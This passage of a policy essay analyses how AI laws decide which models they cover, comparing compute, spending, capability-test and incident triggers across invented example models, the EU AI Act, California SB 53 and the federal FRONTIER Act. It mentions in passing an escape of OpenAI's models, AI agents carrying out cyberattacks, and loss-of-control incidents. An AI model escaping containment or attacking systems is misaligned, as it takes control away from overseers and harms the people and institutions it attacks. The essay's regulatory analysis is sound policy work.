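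A developer could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers. SB 53 addresses the same problem in its revenue threshold by including affiliates' revenue.

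Deciding which spending counts is harder than the proposal suggests. Its definition covers work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to human thinking or above. At a large technology company, the same chips and engineers may also serve advertising, translation and search. Regulators would therefore have to classify spending instead of models, which is difficult too, though it matters only for companies whose spending is near $1 billion. A spending threshold may also cover a rich company with mediocre models, but this does little harm if the company mostly just has to report.

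### Who escapes

A company-based rule exempts small companies by design, and this exemption matters more as costs fall. If the cost of reaching a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would cost about $37 million three years later. A small company could then build a model with abilities that had once brought a developer under the law, without being covered itself.

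Thresholds based on the developer's size also fail to cover people who download open weights. A criminal who runs Kimi K3 on rented chips has trained no model, spent nothing on research and earned no revenue from AI. A firm that offers the model to paying customers may be far too small to meet the threshold. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack on a company network.

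Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they think regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close cooperation between governments. They most confidently support a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using frontier models for defence.

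## Combining triggers and keeping them up to date

Every trigger misses some dangerous models, but different triggers miss different ones, so rule-writers can miss fewer by combining them. For example, a trigger based on company spending can catch an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold if its developer spends billions on AI, but it can miss a small company's distilled model that nearly matches the best. Combining triggers also covers more harmless models, and rule-writers have to keep adjusting the combination as developers get more ability out of each computing operation.

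### Five models, eight triggers

Suppose developers release these five invented models in the same month. The giant is harmless and the other four are dangerous.

| Model | Training operations | Developer | General ability | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 2 × 10^26 | Telecoms group that spent $1.2 billion on general-purpose AI research last year | 18 months behind the best | None |
| Hacking | 8 × 10^24 | Large AI company | 13 months behind | Matches the best at breaking into computers |
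| Biology | 2 × 10^24, on DNA sequences | Start-up with no sales | Not general-purpose | Helps redesign viruses |
| Distilled | 3.6 × 10^24 | Small company | 5 months behind | Gives novices the weapons help its parent model refuses to give |
| Market | 5 × 10^25 | Large AI company | Level with the best | Plans ordinary-looking trades that would crash a stock market, an ability nobody has listed |

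The triggers sort them as follows:

| Trigger | Giant | Hacking | Biology | Distilled | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (US state laws) | False alarm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10^25 operations (EU) | False alarm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 10^23 operations on biological sequences (2023 executive order) | Left out | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
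| Within a year of the best general model | Left out | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Developer spent $1 billion on AI research in a year | False alarm | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Tests for listed abilities | Left out | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Search for unlisted abilities | Left out | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Incident report | Left out | After the event | After the event | After the event | After the event |

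The 10^26 threshold does worst, since it covers only the harmless model. Tests for listed abilities seem to do best, since they would catch three dangerous models and raise no false alarm. But somebody has to run the tests, and all three models are below the general compute thresholds that would require testing. The European Commission could designate the hacking model or the distilled model under Annex XIII, if it learned of the danger in time.

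The market model would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk even after a crash. Trading is not one of the listed kinds of conduct, and the law does not count a fall in share value as property damage, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A rule that applies when a model meets *any* of three triggers (the biological-sequence threshold, the one-year rule or the spending test) would cover all four dangerous models. It would also cover the giant, because of what its developer spends. Dropping the spending test would exclude the giant, but also the hacking model. Rule-writers could still cover that model by requiring a hacking test of every general-purpose model, but then every developer would have to pay for one.

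A single threshold of 10^24 operations for every kind of model would be simpler and cover all four, but it would also cover many outdated models like Falcon 180B.

### Any trigger or all of them

Whether a rule joins its triggers with "or" or "and" matters as much as which triggers it uses. Suppose a regulator has three triggers, each of which misses 40% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 15% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, a rule that joins them with "or" misses 6.4% of the dangerous models (0.4^3) and wrongly covers 38.6% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.85^3).

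| Rule | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models covered, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 4 | 30 |
| Any of the three | 0.6 | 77 |
| All three together | 7.8 | 0.7 |

If checking a model costs $300,000, about what the sample search clause would cost for a model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the developers of the 77 harmless models would spend about $23 million in total. That is a modest sum for catching nearly every dangerous model if the developers only have to run tests, but the burden would be very large if the rule delayed all 77 releases.

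Errors in real triggers are not independent. An efficient model may use too little compute to reach either the 10^25 or the 10^26 threshold, and adding the higher threshold to the lower one catches no extra models. Rule-writers gain most by combining triggers that measure different things, such as compute, test results and spending.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another trigger, based on how well regulators understand a model. Under US chemicals law, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already made in the country, and anything not on the list counts as new and needs clearance. An AI law could similarly cover models unlike any that regulators have studied, and stop covering them once their abilities and risks are familiar. This is attractive for a danger like the market model's, because nobody has to name the ability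 first. But somebody still has to decide which models are unfamiliar. To do that, according to the paper, a law would probably need either a proxy or a regulator with a set procedure for sorting models.

### A cheap filter, then tests, then duties

Most layered proposals use the same order, because the cheapest measurements are also the least precise:

1. **Filter.** Developers report facts they already have, such as training compute, spending, the type of data and whether they distilled the model from another. A model that meets any of the triggers goes to the next step.
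2. **Test.** The developer or an outside tester measures the listed abilities and general ability, and searches for abilities nobody listed.
3. **Fit the duties to the results.** A model with strong hacking ability gets access controls and protection against theft, for instance, and one with no worrying result drops out.

The hacking model would get safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and the distilled model would get safeguards against misuse for biology. The start-up might have to screen its customers. The giant model's developer would pay for tests and then have no further obligations.

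The hardest decision is when to release a model that does well on the safety tests. The giant and the market model both have clean results on every listed danger, so a regulator who looked only at those results would release both. But the market model matches the best models in general ability, while the giant is 18 months behind. A sensible rule would require the expensive search only for models that are near the frontier or have an unusual result. Otherwise, the sample clause's minimum of 0.1% of training operations would require 55 times as much automated searching for the harmless giant as for the distilled model, at a computing cost of about $530,000 against $10,000.

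The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also has tiers, but they depend mainly on the developer's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes three tiers in the July 2026 version, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model, and incident reports |
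| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, and a yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside verifier of whether the safeguards are good enough |

The bottom tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell has duties from the day it crosses the compute threshold. An earlier draft exempted such companies entirely, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The same commentary estimates that about five companies fall in the top tier. The bill measures a company's size on the first day of every month, while California uses the previous calendar year.

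The upper tiers apply only to companies that meet both conditions, which leaves part of the gap open. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a company with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion on research and stay out of the top tier. He would require only one of the two conditions.

None of the four dangerous models is a frontier model under the July text, because all are below 10^26 operations. The bill's emergency power applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use it against these four. For a model above the threshold, a first emergency order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding of imminent risk.

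### Incidents as a trigger

An incident report doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the danger. If the market model causes strange trading, an exchange may notice before any tester thinks to look for it. The California legislature's findings in SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe timely reports as a way for government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge.

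California law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. But the law only encourages reports about models below 10^26 operations, so the developers of the four dangerous models would have no duty to report. A report also does not bring a model under the law's other duties.

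For an incident to work as a trigger, a report about any model would have to lead to tests, however much compute was used to train it. The company's duties should then depend on the test results. If the report itself brought heavy duties, companies would have a strong reason not to recognise incidents. A penalty for hiding a serious incident would give them a reason to disclose it.

The definition of an incident also determines how early the trigger takes effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the state's legislature narrowed several categories to events that caused harm. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model, with or without harm, and excludes evaluations only in its clause on deception. The escape of OpenAI's models might therefore have counted as an incident if the models were above the compute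 threshold. After that escape, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the Act, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

Reports of near misses are the most useful because they arrive before anyone is hurt, but regulators will get many trivial ones if "near miss" is defined loosely. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that how to sort these reports is one of the decisions that will shape California's system for years.

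Incident reports work badly for models that anyone can download. If the distilled model's weights are public, its developer cannot see how people use it, and a criminal will not report a successful attack. Incident reports also do not help when the first incident is a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, because the report would come too late.

### Who may change the threshold

Even a good combination goes out of date, so it matters who can change it and how quickly.

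| Text | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Either | Advice due every year from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A state agency | Either | Yearly from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |

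The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. It can amend the figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi was concerned that tens of models would soon pass a figure based on 2023 technology. In December the figure was still 10^25, and the Commission said it was under review.

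The power to amend a threshold does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The Commission also faces a dilemma, because raising the threshold would exempt many outdated models but also efficient new ones, including some like the market model at 5 × 10^25.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature replaced that power with a weaker one, yearly advice from the California Department of Technology on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must check these definitions against technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It has also asked for public comments through its *Transparency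 in Frontier AI Act* form. The first report is due four weeks after McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold, which raises the question of whether the definitions need updating.

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold number of operations in its definition from 2027, but not the $100 million cost floor, which was fixed in the statute. If the agency had lowered the threshold to cover efficient models, many would still have been exempt because they cost less than $100 million to train.

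### A threshold that can only rise

Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary "increase" the threshold, and the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives gives no power to lower it. The Under Secretary would have to set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the review every two years is limited to whether an increase is justified.

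If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the time of the first review. The official would have to divide the threshold by nine to keep covering the same ability, but the July text does not allow the official to lower it.

One reason to let a regulator raise the threshold but not lower it is that small companies can then plan without worrying that the regulator will suddenly bring them under the law. Congress can still lower the number. David Sacks made a related objection to a draft from Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25, which he said would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rising threshold would also keep the law focused on the most dangerous models if these always took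 more compute than the last ones, but McCandlish's figures make that look doubtful.

King proposes letting the official move the threshold in either direction. Better still, he argues, a model should also qualify by scoring high enough on any of a set of benchmarks that the Department of Commerce would choose and update. This would catch the hacking and distilled models if the benchmarks covered their abilities, though someone would have to test the models. Adding a spending condition to the lower threshold would answer much of Sacks's objection, since a start-up that spent little would not be covered.

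The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November.

### California's November recommendations

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would considerably widen California's AI rules. He had convened a panel of experts after AI agents carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and companies, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). He said the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and use. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. Johnson says the state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses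 to contain a system itself.

Baseline standards for every developer would cover the makers of all five invented models, including the biology start-up, but also the maker of a spam filter. Independent testing at every stage would be far too expensive for that company, so a workable law would still need triggers to decide who has more than the basic duties. Under the recommendations, triggers would determine how much the law requires for each model instead of whether the law covers it. That is an improvement, because a small mistake in the threshold would leave a model with lighter duties instead of none.

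California already has a voluntary system for outside testing. SB 813, signed in 2026, sets up state-approved verifiers but does not require developers to use them, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature starting in January to carry out the new recommendations.

New law can be slow to follow an incident. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Moses notes that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the January after it passes, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, about a year and a half after the incident. The legislature can act faster with a two-thirds vote for urgency, and an existing power to adjust definitions would have been faster still.

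### How much a legislature can delegate

U.S. federal courts limit how far Congress can delegate a definition to an agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains three of these limits.

One legal risk is unclear wording. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, but the Supreme Court ended that in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The paper gives the example of a law on "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that motors of up to three horsepower were small. Manufacturers sued over those above one horsepower, and the department won because its reading was reasonable. Today a court would choose the reading it found most faithful to the statute. A regulator who relied on an implied power to lower a compute threshold would therefore risk a court reading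 the statute differently.

Congress can avoid this by giving the power explicitly, but it has to decide how broad to make it. If the law lets an agency adjust only the number of operations, the agency cannot switch to benchmarks when compute stops working as a trigger. If the law lets the agency use any criterion, two other doctrines become relevant. Under the *major questions* doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. If an agency had used compute for ten years and then added a capability test to catch a new kind of efficient model, a sceptical court might rule that Congress had never clearly approved so large a change.

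The *nondelegation* doctrine forbids Congress to hand over its power to legislate. This limit is currently weak. A law only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But some justices want a stricter test, so a careful statute would state its purpose and list the factors the agency must weigh. The FRONTIER Act's criteria for setting thresholds do this well, but the power that the Act grants with them is too narrow.

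Vagueness is a separate problem. American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty if people cannot tell what the law forbids, but *Legal Considerations* treats unclear scope mainly as a source of practical problems, such as more lawsuits.

The paper balances certainty and flexibility by dividing the definition between Congress and an agency. Congress writes a lasting description of the models it cares about, and the agency turns it into measurable conditions that companies can check. President Biden's executive order had this structure. Companies can rely on the current conditions, while the agency can replace them without a new law.

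Replacing them still takes time. A federal agency must usually publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and publish a final rule, which can take several months to several years. White House review of an important regulation typically adds several months. Congress can set deadlines or shorten these steps, and agencies can skip some of them for good cause. In October 2023, for example, the Department of Commerce waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exporting AI chips to China.

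### How often to review

How often a threshold needs review depends on how fast AI improves. The FRONTIER Act allows two years between reviews, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Even if progress only continues at the rates measured so far, a gap that long makes a large difference:

| Time between changes | Fall in compute needed for the same ability, at threefold progress a year | Growth in the length of hacking tasks models can do, doubling every 4.7 months |
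|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 34-fold |
| 2 years and 180 days | 15-fold | 82-fold |

The last column extends the trend that the UK's AI Security Institute measured, and nobody knows whether that trend will continue for two and a half years. Even so, a year looks like the longest defensible interval between reviews of a compute threshold, and a threshold on hacking ability needs more frequent review. California's yearly advice meets the standard for compute only if the legislature acts on it promptly. If a report in January 2027 led to a law in January 2028, the law would already be a year out of date.

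Progress may slow down as well as speed up, so a review should be able to move a threshold either way. Lawmakers could also have certain events trigger an early review, such as a model below the threshold outperforming one above it, or the leading models passing 90% on a benchmark the law uses. Regulators can observe both without making predictions. If Anthropic had been required to report its compute totals to a regulator in confidence, its efficient models would have triggered a review of the 10^26 threshold well before McCandlish published his figures.

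A California bill introduced in December 2026 would update its limits more often than a yearly review would. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of computing that the five fastest-moving companies could devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Quarterly changes would help the limits keep up with the technology, but large training runs can last longer than three months, so a company might begin one under one limit and finish it under another. The bill could reduce that problem by letting a run finish under the limit in force when it began, though companies would then have a reason to start their largest runs just before each change.
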